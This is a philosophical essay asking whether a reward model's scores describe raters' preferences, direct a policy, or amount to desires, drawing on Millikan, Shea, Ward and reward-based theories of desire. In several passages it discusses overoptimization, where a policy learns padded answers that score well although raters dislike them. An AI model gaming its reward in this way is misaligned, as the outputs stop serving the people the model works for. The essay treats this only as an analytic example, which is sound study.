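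Law instead concludes from the variety of norms that one state with one content can have both directions of fit. Suppose someone will pay you a vast sum to believe that pixies are marching along the nearest wall, and you come to believe it. You ought to give up the belief because it is false, but also to keep it because you will be paid. Law sees no contradiction, because the two "oughts" are of different kinds.

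A company might be in a similar position if it knows its reward model is wrong about padding but can't retrain it before a release. The example shows why an engineer's decision to keep a score proves little about what kind of state the score is. It doesn't fully establish Law's conclusion, though. The money is a reason to keep believing in the pixies, but not to put pixies on the wall, and the release date doesn't give the company a reason to make raters like padding. Both cases include a reason to keep the state but no reason to change the world to match it, which desire also involves.

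### Besires

Philosophers call a state that is both belief-like and desire-like a "besire". The idea appeals to people who think that judging an action to be right can motivate someone to do it without a separate desire. Smith called the idea incoherent because the same state can't tend both to disappear and to persist when its owner perceives that its content is false.

*Against representations with two directions of fit* gives a version of the argument in terms of what ought to change. In the padded case, the padded answer scores higher, but raters prefer the concise one. If both the score and the raters were at fault, both should change. The concise answer would then score higher, raters would prefer the padded one, and the disagreement would be as large as before. Both should then change again, without end.

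Frost finds a gap in Smith's version. A state can't both yield to contrary appearances and persist despite them, but it can yield to them and also move someone to act. Beliefs often survive for a while despite contrary appearances, and a state could influence what its owner does during that time. Smith's account therefore allows a state that would give way to the evidence but moves its owner to make p true in the meantime.

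*A State of Besire* (2021) argues that hope is a real example. Like a belief, and unlike a mere desire, a hope can be faulted for being groundless. A novelist whose self-published book has sold 20 copies may hope to win the Nobel Prize, but his hope is groundless and will probably vanish when the committee announces the winner. Yet hope, like desire, can survive evidence that would end a belief. When Brown's boss tells him that he won't get a raise, he stops believing that he will, but he may go on hoping until he sees his next paycheck. The paper also argues that hope is more than a belief added to a desire. Vera and Alex both have lottery tickets, think that winning is possible but unlikely, and would like to win. Only Alex hopes to win, and he keeps imagining what he would buy.

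The paper proposes that a state is belief-like if it tends to lapse when there is evidence against p, and desire-like if it tends to persist despite such evidence. A state can be both if it survives strong but inconclusive evidence and lapses when the evidence is conclusive. A reward model's leanings might well count as both, since they can outlast many thousands of opposing comparisons and still shrink when there are enough. But so would any prediction that starts from a strong assumption and changes slowly. Alex's case is convincing because he looks forward to the draw and thinks about spending the money, and the standard leaves this out.

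### Two contents in one score

The argument against besires is widely accepted to apply only to states that have both directions of fit towards the *same* content. *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?* defends the view that wanting to do something just is believing that one has a reason to do it. Wanting to read Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, for example, is believing that there is a reason to read it. That state represents as true that there is a reason to read the book, and it represents reading the book as something to be made true. The state should change if there turns out to be no such reason, but if there is a reason and the book remains unread, the person should read it, so the two requirements don't conflict.

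A reward model's score could likewise have two contents, "raters prefer the padded answer" and "produce the padded answer". In the kettle case, the first would be false of the raters and the policy would satisfy the second, which is not a contradiction. The endless reversal doesn't arise either. When developers retrain the reward model on raters' choices, the score comes to favor the concise answer, and training against the new score then changes the policy. So the argument that a state can't both yield and persist doesn't rule out a besire here. The philosopher Ruth Millikan thinks that some simple signals do describe and direct at once.

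That leaves open whether the score has the second content. The view that desires are beliefs about reasons offers little support for thinking it does, because "raters prefer the padded answer" isn't about reasons. The raters' preference gives a reason to produce that answer only to someone who cares about pleasing them.

A small change to the training program makes it seem doubtful that the content "produce the padded answer" belongs to the network itself. Suppose an engineer wants examples of bad answers and puts a minus sign in front of the score, so that training makes low-scoring outputs more common. The padded answer's score of 3.0 now steers the policy away from padding. If the score's role in training gave it the content "produce the padded answer", its content must now be "avoid the padded answer", even though the network is unchanged and gives the same text the same score.

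A person's desires could be miswired too. If a surgeon crossed a man's nerves so that reaching for a cup pushed it away, he would still want the tea. We could tell because he would be annoyed when the cup moved away, try the other hand, and ask someone to pass it to him. A reward model that only returns scores gives us no comparable evidence for "produce" over "avoid" once the engineer has added the minus sign. Its prediction about raters is still 88%, and the 80 raters who chose the concise answer still show that it is wrong.

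## How the use of a signal settles what it says

Reversing the sign of a score would reverse its effect on training without changing the network, which made it hard to read "produce the padded answer" into the score itself. Several theories of representation are compatible with this result because they hold that whether a signal describes or directs depends at least partly on its consumer, the mechanism that uses it. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, adapts Anscombe's example to a single grocery list. With the same words on it, the list is directive if someone shops from it and descriptive if someone uses it as an inventory of what is in the bag.

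These theories give the strongest case that training gives scores a world-to-mind direction. During policy training, the consumer of a score is the optimizer, the program that changes the policy's weights. The optimizer never compares a score with raters' opinions, so it changes only the policy. If consumers determine content, a score used this way looks like an instruction, whatever the network learned to predict.

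### Signals to a receiver with no choice

David Lewis introduced signaling games in *Convention* (1969) to explain how conventions such as the meanings of signals could arise. The simplest game has two states of the world, two signals and two acts. A sender observes the state and sends a signal, and a receiver who can't observe the state chooses an act. A different act is right in each state, and both players earn a point if the receiver chooses it. Each player has four strategies, so there are 16 combinations. If the two states are equally likely, two combinations succeed every time, two fail every time, and twelve succeed half the time. Lewis called the two that always succeed signaling systems.

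In a signaling system, each signal goes with one state and one act, so it could equally well mean "it's raining" or "take an umbrella". *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* (2012) describes such meanings as apparent hybrids of assertions and directives. As Huttegger explains in *Evolutionary explanations of indicatives and imperatives* (2007), Lewis separated the two by asking who has to deliberate. The signal is a statement if the sender just reports the state and the receiver has to work out what to do, and a command if the sender works out what should happen and the receiver just acts.

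Vervet monkeys seem to use both signals that inform and signals that command. When they hear the alarm for a snake, they stand on two legs and look around, so they still have to decide what to do. The alarm for a leopard is more like a command, because it usually sends them straight up a tree. A doctor who tells a patient what to do without explaining what is wrong is also giving a command in this sense.

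The players don't need minds. Lewis assumed that they choose rationally and share knowledge of their situation, but *Communication and Representation* (2020) recounts how the philosopher Brian Skyrms dropped both assumptions and showed that natural selection can produce the same kind of signaling. So a reward model can be a sender and an optimizer a receiver. Only the reward model judges the padded answer about descaling a kettle, which it scores 3.0. The optimizer can only apply a fixed rule to that score, so on Lewis's test the score is closer to a command than to a statement.

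A score can't be a command just because its receiver follows a fixed rule. The program that fits the reward model also follows one, so scores would be commands even while that program was using raters' choices to correct them. A better test seems to be whether the receiver can act on the score alone. The fitting program can't, because the same two scores lead to opposite adjustments depending on which answer the rater picked.

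Chen (2025), in *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives*, builds a similar test into a signaling game. Each message has two parts. One part reports something about the world. The other marks whether that report is enough to determine the right act or the receiver must also consult a fact the sender can't observe. Chen interprets the marker as imperative if the report is enough and indicative if it isn't. In simulations, players learned by trial and error to use the two parts this way in about a third of the runs that ended in perfect coordination.

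By Chen's standard, a raw score isn't quite a command even during policy training, because the optimizer compares it with the policy's typical score on the prompt. A score of 3.0 makes the padded answer more likely if the typical score is 2.0, but less likely if the typical score has risen to 3.5. The direction of the update depends on the difference (+1.0 or −0.5), which a program outside the reward model calculates.

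Someone who thinks that scores are commands could reply that subtracting a typical score involves no discretion. An officer who tells a soldier to stand two paces behind the next man has given an order, even though the soldier has to look to see where that man is. This is a fair defense of classing scores as commands under Lewis's own test, which depends on who decides. But the officer's words specify what the soldier should look at, whereas the number 3.0 doesn't refer to a typical score.

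### One score, several receivers

Chen also reports an objection from Kevin Zollman, who thinks a command should carry full information about the act but not the state, and a statement should carry full information about the state but not the act. In Huttegger's model, signals carry full information about both. Zollman gets the asymmetry from a game in which one sender has two receivers who must do different things. The sender can send both the same message about the state, to which they respond in opposite ways. That message is a statement, because it identifies the state but not what a receiver will do. The sender can instead send them different messages, with both receivers responding to any given message in the same way. Those messages are commands, because each identifies an act but not the state.

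The minus sign can create the arrangement that Zollman classes as a statement. Suppose a company trains two policies on the same scores, but the second policy's optimizer reverses their signs. Both optimizers receive 3.0 for the padded answer, but the first makes that answer more common and the second makes it rarer. The score carries the same information about raters in both cases, but someone who knew only the score couldn't tell what an optimizer would do with it.

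A reward model's scores often have several receivers, even when no one flips their sign. Developers may use the same scores to train a policy, pick the best of several responses, and compare two finished policies. Zollman's standard favors reading the scores as descriptions when they have many uses. The case for reading them as commands is strongest when they serve a single optimizer. Both readings hold only to a degree, because scores never carry perfect information about raters.

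It would be strange if connecting a second optimizer changed what the score meant for the first. A natural way to avoid this is to let a score have different contents for different users. Millikan's account allows this, because she holds that one representation can have two contents at once.

### The hen's food call

Millikan bases content on proper functions. Roughly, the proper function of a type of thing is what past things of that type did that explains why they keep being reproduced. It needn't be what they usually do. The eyeblink reflex may go off uselessly most of the time, but it spread because it sometimes kept things out of the eye.

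On her account, a directive representation has the function of guiding the mechanisms that use it to produce what it represents, as a blueprint guides builders. A descriptive representation adapts its users to a condition that must hold for their use of it to succeed. For example, someone who goes to the hall closet when it rains because they believe there is an umbrella there will get what they went for only if the umbrella is there.

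Some representations both describe and direct. Millikan calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the animal in the Doctor Dolittle books with a head at each end. Her main example is a hen's food call. The call has survived because it brings chicks to food, so it is directive, meaning something like "come here now and eat". But coming does the chicks good only if food is there, so the call is also descriptive, meaning "here's food now". Millikan assumes that the call leads the chicks directly to action, without their reasoning from a belief about food and a desire to eat. She considers such signals more primitive than separate beliefs and desires, which are useful only to a creature that can reason from the two together to an action.

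A reward model's score fits this pattern well. Developers keep building reward models because optimizers that use them have often produced policies that raters like. A high score therefore has the function of guiding an optimizer to make similar outputs more common, and its directive content is roughly "more of this". Making those outputs more common produces a policy that raters like only if raters do prefer them, so the score also has the descriptive content "raters prefer this". The optimizer uses the score to update the policy without reasoning about what would please raters. In the kettle case, the policy writes padded answers more often although raters dislike them, just as chicks might run to a hen that called where there was no food.

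Millikan applies her account not only to evolved signals like the hen's call but also to words and grammatical forms, which people reproduce for their own purposes. Imperative sentences, for example, have a directive function because speakers keep using the form when it gets results. The account can therefore apply to reward models, which also spread because they serve people's purposes. But directive content wouldn't show that a reward model wants anything, since imperative sentences have it too and nobody supposes that they want anything.

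A reward model's scores can have a proper function even if the model or the text it scores is new. Millikan derives the functions of new states from the mechanisms that produce and use them, so even a desire to climb Mount Everest backward can have a proper function.

Millikan's account also makes content less sensitive to the minus sign than a theory that considers only the present consumer. Functions come from history, and one engineer's unusual use doesn't cancel that history. She points out that the function of a public expression can differ from what a speaker intends on a given occasion. The padded answer's score would likewise keep the function of promoting that answer, even while the engineer used it for something else. If developers regularly reversed the scores, and kept building reward models because the reversed scores were useful, scores in that tradition would acquire the opposite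 function.

On Millikan's account, the immediate user of the scores during fitting is the fitting program, which works whether or not they are accurate. If a score gap badly mispredicts raters, the program makes a larger correction and does its job equally well. The condition "raters prefer this" therefore doesn't have to hold for the program to succeed. If scores describe raters at this stage, they do so because fitting prepares them for later uses that depend on their accuracy. A score's descriptive content, like its directive content, thus seems to depend on later use rather than on fitting alone.

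### Conditions that explain success

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, keeps much of this approach but does without consumers. He covers representations simpler than beliefs and desires, such as those that control movement. He starts from a system's task functions. These are outcomes that the system produces robustly and that were stabilized by evolution, by learning or by their contribution to the system's survival. An internal state that correlates with a condition represents that condition if the correlation directly helps to explain how the system achieves those outcomes.

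R has the directive content "produce C" if the explanation depends on R producing C. It has the descriptive content "C obtains" if the explanation depends on C obtaining when R occurs, in a way that doesn't involve R producing C. According to Shea, a directive state would have no point if C already obtained, whereas the point of a descriptive state is that C does obtain, or is likely to by the time the system acts.

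The clause about the route is necessary because any successful command makes its own content true, and that alone shouldn't make it a description. But some commands also describe. When the brain issues a command to hold the right arm out, muscles in the legs and pelvis tense before any feedback from the arm arrives. They rely on the command as a sign that the arm will soon be up. They would keep the body balanced just as well if they relied on some other sign, so the command also has the descriptive content that the arm is raised.

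Shea's account has different implications for a reward model depending on what counts as the system. Suppose the system is the reward model alone during fitting, and its task is to match raters' choices. It succeeds because raters tend to prefer the outputs it scores highly, and the scores don't have to produce anything further, so they are descriptive. Butlin (2022) draws a related contrast in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*. Supervised learning, which developers use to fit reward models, and reinforcement learning both teach a system to respond selectively to inputs, but only reinforcement learning is sensitive to the instrumental value of outputs. Fitting favors accurate predictions regardless of their later effects, so it doesn't give the scores the function of changing a policy.

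Suppose instead that the system includes the reward model, the optimizer and the policy, and that its task is to arrive at a policy that raters like. Shea allows that artifacts such as control mechanisms often have the features that make talk of representation useful. A high score contributes to the task both by making an output more common and by occurring when raters prefer that output, as they would with or without the score. The score then meets both definitions. Shea concludes the same about the honeybee's dance, which correlates both with where the nectar is and with where the other bees fly.

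Another of Shea's examples suggests a different answer. In a model of choice in the prefrontal cortex, one state carries evidence about both the color and motion of a display. A separate signal indicates which of them will earn a reward on this trial, and the system turns the relevant evidence into a state that drives a left or right response. Shea classes the evidence as descriptive and the state that drives the response as directive, and finds no pushmi-pullyu representation. Policy training has a similar structure. The raw score carries evidence about raters, another number gives the policy's typical score, and the difference between them drives the update. On this analogy, the directive content belongs to the difference, which the optimizer computes outside the reward model.

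The analogy with the prefrontal cortex fits standard training better than the analogy with the bee's dance, because the difference, not the raw score, determines the direction of the update. But that depends on how engineers wrote the program. A cruder optimizer could multiply each change to the weights by the raw score, without subtracting anything, and then there would be a stronger case for calling the score directive.

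Shea also discusses a stricter view, that a state can direct a system to bring about C only if the system can detect when C has come about and then stop. Scores would fail this test, because the reward model gives the thousandth padded answer the same 3.0 it gave the first. Only the optimizer tracks how the policy has changed. Shea rejects the requirement because it would rule out directive content in many simple states whose effects clearly explain a system's success. He treats tracking a goal as an extra level of sophistication, along with setting priorities among competing goals.

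### Commands and triggers

Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, asks what makes a state that shapes behavior a representation. The heart's contractions distribute oxygen, but it would be strange to say the heart commands the blood to distribute it. A motoneuron's firing makes a muscle contract without representing the command "contract". Ward calls such states triggers.

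On her account, a directive state is a representation only if it can bring about its outcome through different behaviors. A state of the premotor cortex that leads to grasping passes this test because it can produce a grasp with different fingers or from a different starting position. A person's intention to get the last ingredient for dinner also passes, because they might go to a shop, ask a neighbor or look in the garden. It passes even if they always go to the shop, provided they would do something else if it were shut. The state must also make a specific contribution, which means roughly that small changes in the state produce small changes in the outcome. The parts of the brain that keep a person upright help them throw a ball, but don't represent throwing because their contribution isn't specific in this way.

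Lewis and Ward seem to draw opposite conclusions when the response to a signal is fixed. Lewis thinks a fixed response brings the signal closer to a command, while Ward thinks it shows that there is no directive representation. Ward replies that theories like Lewis's assume that a signal represents something and address only what kind of content it has. A fixed response can't be enough for representation, because the heart would then be giving orders to the blood.

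A single score looks like a trigger on Ward's test. The padded answer's score of 3.0 can make that answer more common only by scaling a change to the policy's weights. If engineers freeze those weights, the score doesn't make the answer more common in some other way. The Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine, is similar. The angle of its arms controls a valve only by moving a series of linked parts, so Ward denies that the angle represents what the valve should do.

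One could object that no two updates are the same, since a score of 3.0 changes the weights differently for a poem than for an answer about kettles. But these updates also promote different outputs, so they aren't different ways to reach one outcome. Even two updates that promote the same answer will differ in detail, though, and Ward faces a similar problem with the heart, which can beat 80 or 90 times a minute. One of her replies is that the purpose of an explanation settles how finely to divide behaviors, although whether something is a representation then depends on that purpose. Another is to count two behaviors as different only if the consumer treats them as different. An optimizer runs the same instructions whatever the text, so on this reply the score remains a trigger.

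Ward's account doesn't refute the pushmi-pullyu reading, because she considers only purely directive representations and sets aside those that also describe. A score might count as a representation because it carries information about raters, and its effect on training might then also give it directive content.

### The whole scoring function

The case for a directive representation is better if the relevant state is the whole scoring function, which assigns a score to every possible output. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, give a reason to consider scores together. They say a reward of "7" has no meaning until it is tied to something else, which they take to be an ordering of policies from better to worse, so two sets of numbers that produce the same ordering mean the same thing. This view suits reward models, whose scores have an arbitrary zero.

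Many outputs can satisfy one scoring function. If the function gives high scores to thorough answers about kettles, a policy might score well by listing steps, explaining the chemistry or adding warnings. If developers penalized lists, further training could shift the policy towards explanations. This meets Ward's requirement that the result stay the same while the means vary. The scoring function's contribution is also specific, since a small rise in one output's score makes that output slightly more common. A single score would then be only one step by which the scoring function takes effect.

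But the result is hard to identify. If it is a policy that raters like, training doesn't produce it reliably, because overoptimization leads to outputs that score well but raters dislike. If it is only a policy whose outputs score highly, Ward's test becomes very easy to pass. Developers could replace the reward model with a program that counts words, and a policy could lengthen its answers by repeating itself, digressing or adding examples. Under the test, the word counter would then be a directive representation of long answers.

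Ward might accept this. She counts a flashing yellow light at an intersection as directive because drivers can be cautious in several ways. But if she accepts it, directive representation requires nothing special to a network trained on human choices.

The flexibility also comes from the optimizer and the policy, not from the reward model. The premotor state similarly relies on later stages of the motor system to adjust the grasp, so this reliance isn't a problem in itself. But those stages and the premotor cortex belong to one animal, whereas engineers connect a reward model to an optimizer for a training run and can then disconnect it. Someone who attributes the directive representation to the reward model has to explain why that representation doesn't belong to the larger system that includes the optimizer and the policy.

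Even if the scoring function is directive, there are goals it can't represent. Abel and Ho describe a theorem about reward functions that depend only on the current situation. In any finite decision problem of the standard kind, some set of acceptable policies exists that no such function can separate from the unacceptable ones. Suppose developers want a policy to answer two prompts both formally or both informally, but never to mix the two styles. Let F₁ and I₁ be the scores of the formal and informal answers to one prompt, and F₂ and I₂ the scores for the other. For the totals to favor consistency, two of the requirements are:

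F₁ + F₂ > F₁ + I₂, so F₂ > I₂

I₁ + I₂ > I₁ + F₂, so I₂ > F₂

No scores meet both requirements, so a reward model that scores each answer separately can't direct a policy simply to be consistent, even if that is what developers or raters want.

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually treat reward functions as directive. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) describe the standard division, in which a state representation describes the environment and a reward function specifies what is desirable. They doubt that the two are so separate in living creatures and propose that both arise from a creature's goals. In any case, the standard division reflects the role a designer gives a reward function, and a designer can give the same role to a network trained for prediction.

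de Font Reaulx argues in a set of slides that reward signals inform a system about value and don't constitute it. On this view, a score could remain a piece of evidence throughout policy training, and the optimizer would be acting on that evidence. The proposal suits reward models better than it suits many other sources of reward. A program that gives 1 for a win at chess isn't predicting anything, so no further fact about people could show that the 1 was mistaken, as raters' choices can for a reward model's score.

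### Verdicts on content

The accounts give these results when applied to the padded answer's score:

| Account | During fitting | During policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis | Closer to a statement, if the test is whether the receiver can act on the score alone | Closer to a command, though the optimizer also uses the typical score |
| Millikan | Descriptive only in view of later uses | Both "raters prefer this" and "more of this" |
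| Shea | Descriptive | Both, or descriptive only if the difference from the typical score does the directing |
| Ward, single score | No directive representation | A trigger, unless its descriptive role already makes it a representation |
| Ward, whole scoring function | No directive representation, since no policy changes to fit it | Arguably a directive representation, belonging to the training arrangement |

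The case for some directive content during policy training is therefore fairly good, but it rests mostly on facts outside the network. Suppose developers connect one of two identical reward models to an optimizer and use the other only to forecast survey results. Both make the same predictions, but on Shea's account only the connected copy's score could also direct a policy to write the padded answer, and it would lose that content if the optimizer were disconnected. Millikan might assign the directive function to both copies because of their shared history, even though the survey copy's score never changes any policy. Directive content of either sort could amount to a desire only if it meets whatever other requirements desires have.

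## What theories of desire ask of a reward model

Even if policy training gives a reward model's scores the content "more of this", that isn't enough for desire, since a stop sign directs drivers without wanting them to stop. Philosophers disagree about what else a desire requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups their theories by the feature of desire that each treats as essential:

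| Theory | What it takes to desire that p |
|---|---|
| Action-based | Being disposed to do whatever one believes will bring p about |
| Pleasure-based | Being disposed to enjoy its seeming that p, and to dislike its seeming that not-p |
| Good-based | Believing that p is good, or having p appear good |
| Attention-based | Having one's attention keep returning to reasons in favor of p |
| Reward-based | Using representations of p to drive reward-based learning |
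| Holistic | Having enough of the features that usually go with desire |

The pleasure-based and attention-based theories offer the least support for desires in reward models. Nothing suggests that a reward model enjoys the texts it scores highly, and Galen Strawson, who defends a pleasure-based theory, thinks that every desire requires consciousness. The attention-based theory is about thoughts that keep coming back. A reward model processes one text, returns a score and retains nothing, so no thought could come back to it. The mechanism that engineers call attention, found in reward models built from language models, only controls how much the other words in a text affect the processing of each word.

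### A disposition to act

Most philosophers assume an action-based theory. *The Nature of Desire* (Lauria and Deonna 2017) describes the idea that desires are essentially motivational states as the main dogma of the subject. On the simplest version, to want something is just to be disposed to act in ways that bring it about. But then a woman who tends to stutter would count as wanting to stutter. The version in the table avoids this by requiring that she be disposed to do whatever she *believes* will bring it about.

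A reward model outputs only a number, but its high scores for padded answers tend to make such answers more common during policy training. On the simplest version, it might therefore count as wanting them, for the same bad reason that the woman counts as wanting to stutter. On the stricter version, it wants them only if it would do something different when it believed that high scores would fail to produce them. In the earlier example, where an engineer puts a minus sign in front of the scores, a system that wanted padded answers and knew about the sign would start giving them low scores.

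A standard reward model receives only a prompt and an answer, so it has no information about whether training promotes high-scoring or low-scoring answers. Researchers could add a sentence to the prompt saying that training now promotes low-scoring ones. If a model that normally favors padded answers then gave them lower scores, and a sentence about an irrelevant change had no such effect, that would be some evidence of a disposition to bring about padded answers by whatever means were available. There is little reason to expect this result, because the loss that shaped the network depended only on raters' choices, not on what happened to a policy afterwards.

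Even a system that can only return numbers might have enough output to act. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), consider a similar worry about language models, which mostly just produce text. They reply that people do a great deal through text, and that a person who could act only by writing could still have beliefs and desires. Similarly, a man who can move only one eyelid can still want water, and he shows it by blinking in whatever way will get his nurse to bring some.

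Goldstein and Levinstein use Robert Stalnaker's joint definition of belief and desire, on which someone who wants a thing tends to do whatever would get it if their beliefs were true. They ask whether a language model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. Some evidence suggests the outputs are that stable. One experiment they cite used a game in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. An earlier version of ChatGPT tended to propose more generous splits after playing the second role. Coding agents, language models with tools such as code editors, provide stronger evidence because they break a task into parts, run tests, and try something else when a plan fails.

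Slightly rewording a prompt can greatly change a model's behavior, which Goldstein and Levinstein regard as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that the model has desires. Users also set a coding agent's goals, and each session starts without memories of earlier ones. One possible reply is that every conversation creates a separate agent with its own desires. Another is that the varied behavior serves a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open.

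Holistic theorists attribute desires to make sense of what a system does. They look for a stable goal that the system pursues by changing its behavior, as a coding agent does when it rewrites code after a failed test. A reward model gives the same text the same score every time, even if its high scores for padded answers fail to produce such answers. The hypothesis that it predicts raters' choices already explains nearly all of its behavior, so these theorists have little reason to attribute a desire to it as well.

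Another version of the action-based theory says that a desire is a state whose *function* is to produce action, whether or not it disposes anyone to act. The action must still be taken by whatever has the desire, so a reward model's scores don't count as desires on this version. The scores arguably have the function of guiding an optimizer, but the optimizer's changes to a policy aren't actions of the reward model.

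Defenders of desire in reward models could also object to making action essential to desire. People seem to want things that no action could bring about, such as never having been born, or a committee deciding in their favor regardless of what they do. Action theorists can call these mere wishes. In any case, someone who wishes she had never been born also has many desires that she acts on, whereas a reward model would have only idle wishes.

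### A good answer and a good outcome

Lauria and Deonna contrast the motivational view with the view, which goes back at least to Aristotle, that wanting something is evaluating it positively. This second view seems to suit reward models better, because scoring looks like a kind of evaluation and it doesn't require action.

If the scores represent only what raters prefer, however, they don't meet the condition. A pollster can know that most voters favor a candidate and still think she would be terrible in office. Likewise, the fact that raters prefer a padded answer doesn't imply that it is good, and a network could represent their preference without representing anything about whether the answer is good.

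Suppose instead that a reward model does represent quality, so that a high score means something like "this is a good answer". There would still be a gap between that judgment and a desire. On most theories, desires are for states of affairs, such as Nora's drinking a cup of tea. For a reward model, the relevant state of affairs would be a policy's writing padded answers. Judging that a text is good *as an answer* is different from judging that it would be good for a policy to write it, just as a museum expert can judge that a painting is an excellent forgery without thinking it good that somebody forged it. A standard reward model receives the text but no information about whether a policy will write more like it.

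Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie compare desire to perception instead of belief. On their view, to want something is for it to *appear* good. This explains how someone can believe that going to the dentist would be good without wanting to go. A reward model's score might be closer to an appearance than to a considered belief, since the network produces it without weighing reasons. But to count as a desire, the score would still have to represent something as good, and it may not.

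The theory also has trouble with animals. Rats seem to want to get away from cats, although they probably don't represent anything as good. A defender could relax the condition so that a rat's response to a cat counts as representing escape as good. That would also make it easier for a reward model to qualify. But the relaxed condition is plausible for the rat because the rat runs, and a reward model does nothing comparable.

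### The theory that fits best

The reward-based theory of desire requires neither action nor feeling. Timothy Schroeder developed it in 2004 and defended it with Nomy Arpaly in 2014. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) explains that part of the theory's appeal is how it handles Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who turns on every radio he comes across. He gets no pleasure from this and can give no reason for it. Action-based theories imply that he wants the radios on, which seems wrong.

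Arpaly and Schroeder say that to want something for its own sake is to constitute it as a reward, and that a reward is whatever triggers a particular type of learning. In their example, Juan is learning to dance. He steps back as his partner approaches, and she smiles. If his brain responds with a positive learning signal, making him more likely to take that step again, then the smile is a reward. In that case, Juan wants her to smile, or wants something the smile shows, such as her approval.

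On this account, the brain constantly calculates how much reward it is receiving and how much it expected, and it learns from the difference. Policy training has much the same structure. If the padded answer scores 3.0 and the policy's typical score on the prompt is 2.0, the two cases match like this:

| Part of the process | Juan | Policy training |
|---|---|---|
| What the system represents | His partner's smile | A padded answer |
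| Reward received | Approval | A score of 3.0 |
| Reward expected | Less approval than he got | The typical score, 2.0 |
| Learning signal | Positive | +1.0 |
| Result | He steps back more often | The policy writes padded answers more often |

The match also holds for expected rewards. Pober describes a 1992 experiment in which monkeys got apple juice if they pressed the left of two levers when a light blinked. At first, the neurons that carry the learning signal became more active when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned the task, the neurons responded to the light instead of the juice. Similarly, once a policy's typical score has risen to 3.0, another padded answer that scores 3.0 produces no learning signal, leaving aside the penalty for drift.

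The monkeys presumably still wanted the juice, so a desire can't be a momentary signal. Schroeder identifies a desire for something with a lasting arrangement in which representations of that thing, if they occur, help produce reward signals. Pober compares this to a light bulb that stays wired to its switch while the light is off. A frozen reward model connected to an optimizer fits this description closely. Nothing happens in it between texts, but whenever it receives a padded answer, its representation of the padding raises the score and so affects the learning signal.

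Tan (2019), in *Can Machines Have Desires?*, concludes that the theory allows some machine-learning systems to have desires, provided they can represent the right things. Tan's main example is the actor-critic model, in which one part chooses actions and another estimates how well things will go. Unlike an actor-critic system, a frozen reward model doesn't learn from rewards and only supplies them to something else.

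### Learning in a different network

The most serious objection to applying the theory to reward models is that they produce a learning signal for a different system. Juan's brain both produces the signal and changes because of it, whereas a reward model's weights stay fixed during policy training and only the policy's weights change. According to the encyclopedia's formulation, an organism desires something if *it* uses representations of that thing to drive reward-based learning, which most naturally means the organism's own learning.

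Suppose a piano teacher winces at wrong notes and her pupil learns to avoid them. On the reward-based theory, this learning is evidence that the pupil wants to avoid the wince, or the disapproval it expresses, but not that the teacher wants anything, since she may wince automatically. Similarly, a policy's response to a reward model's scores is poor evidence that the reward model has desires.

A defender could point out that a brain has separate parts too. Schroeder locates the reward system in several connected structures deep in the brain, which send signals to other areas that control movement. So desire can't be ruled out just because one part produces a signal and another part changes. This reply is reasonable, but it works for Juan because all the parts belong to him. For a reward model, it would at most support attributing a desire to a larger system that includes the policy.

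The theory also may not extend beyond animals. Arpaly and Schroeder identified desire with reward learning by starting from the actions, feelings and thoughts that desires cause and looking for the part of the brain responsible. Their evidence comes from creatures in which reward learning has all these effects, and a reward model has almost none of them. Philosophers might still be able to recognize desire in a machine that neither acts nor feels, just as chemists, who identified water with H₂O in a roughly similar way, can now recognize water where nobody would have expected it.

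Pober mentions a variation on Radioman that illustrates this doubt. In it, Radioman's brain produces the right learning signal when he turns on a radio, but nothing else about him changes, so he still takes no pleasure in it and has no reason to do it. Anyone who thinks this man doesn't want the radios on has a reason to reject the reward-based theory, and a reward model resembles him closely. The encyclopedia reports a similar objection, that it is hard to believe a creature could want sunny days if sunshine never pleased it and it would do nothing to bring sunshine about.

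### Before and after the reward

Pober accepts that desires are states of the reward system but thinks Arpaly and Schroeder chose the wrong ones. In one of his examples, Marge expects to hate frog legs, tries them to be polite, and loves them. In another, Homer buys a Milky Way because he adored them as a child. His mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it much too sweet. If desires depend on the reward a person receives, Marge wanted frog legs before she tasted them and Homer didn't want the Milky Way, which seems backwards. Arpaly and Schroeder could reply that Marge had always wanted things that taste like chicken and didn't know that frog legs do. Pober agrees that such replies are available and doesn't rest his case on the examples.

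Pober's main argument is that a desire has to be active before someone gets what they want, or it couldn't move them to get it, while a response to a reward comes only once the reward has arrived. He concludes that a desire is a state that responds to signs of a coming reward, like the trained monkeys' response to the light.

This revision makes the theory much less favorable to reward models. A standard reward model scores an answer after the policy has finished writing it, so the score can't have prompted the policy to write that answer. In policy training, expected reward corresponds to the estimate of how well the policy will score, which usually comes from a program or network other than the reward model. If anything in policy training is a desire on Pober's version, that estimate is a better candidate than the reward model's score.

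Arpaly and Schroeder considered identifying desires with expected reward but rejected the idea because expectations are predictions. They argue that predictions are true or false and desires are neither. This argument applies to a reward model's score as a prediction of raters' choices, but not as the reward used to train a policy. A score of 3.0 for the padded answer can be wrong about raters, but it can't be wrong as the policy's reward, because that reward is whatever number the reward model returns. Arpaly and Schroeder hold a similar view of the brain, in which the received-reward signal constitutes the amount of reward the animal is getting rather than representing it.

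Pober replies that a desire can have the same content as a prediction, since someone may both believe that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow and want it to be. The two states differ in what the person should do with each if the morning is gray. If Pober is right, making predictions doesn't disqualify a reward model from having desires. But something would then have to use the prediction the way people use desires, and a reward model only returns its prediction.

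### Birds, pandas and Atari games

Fred Dretske, whose work inspired the reward-based theory, also proposed conditions for being an agent, meaning something that acts and doesn't merely move or react. In the example that Butlin uses to explain them, a bird learns to eat red pellets:

1. Some internal state of the bird goes with the presence of red pellets.
2. The bird learns to peck when it is in that state.
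3. It learns this partly *because* the state goes with red pellets.

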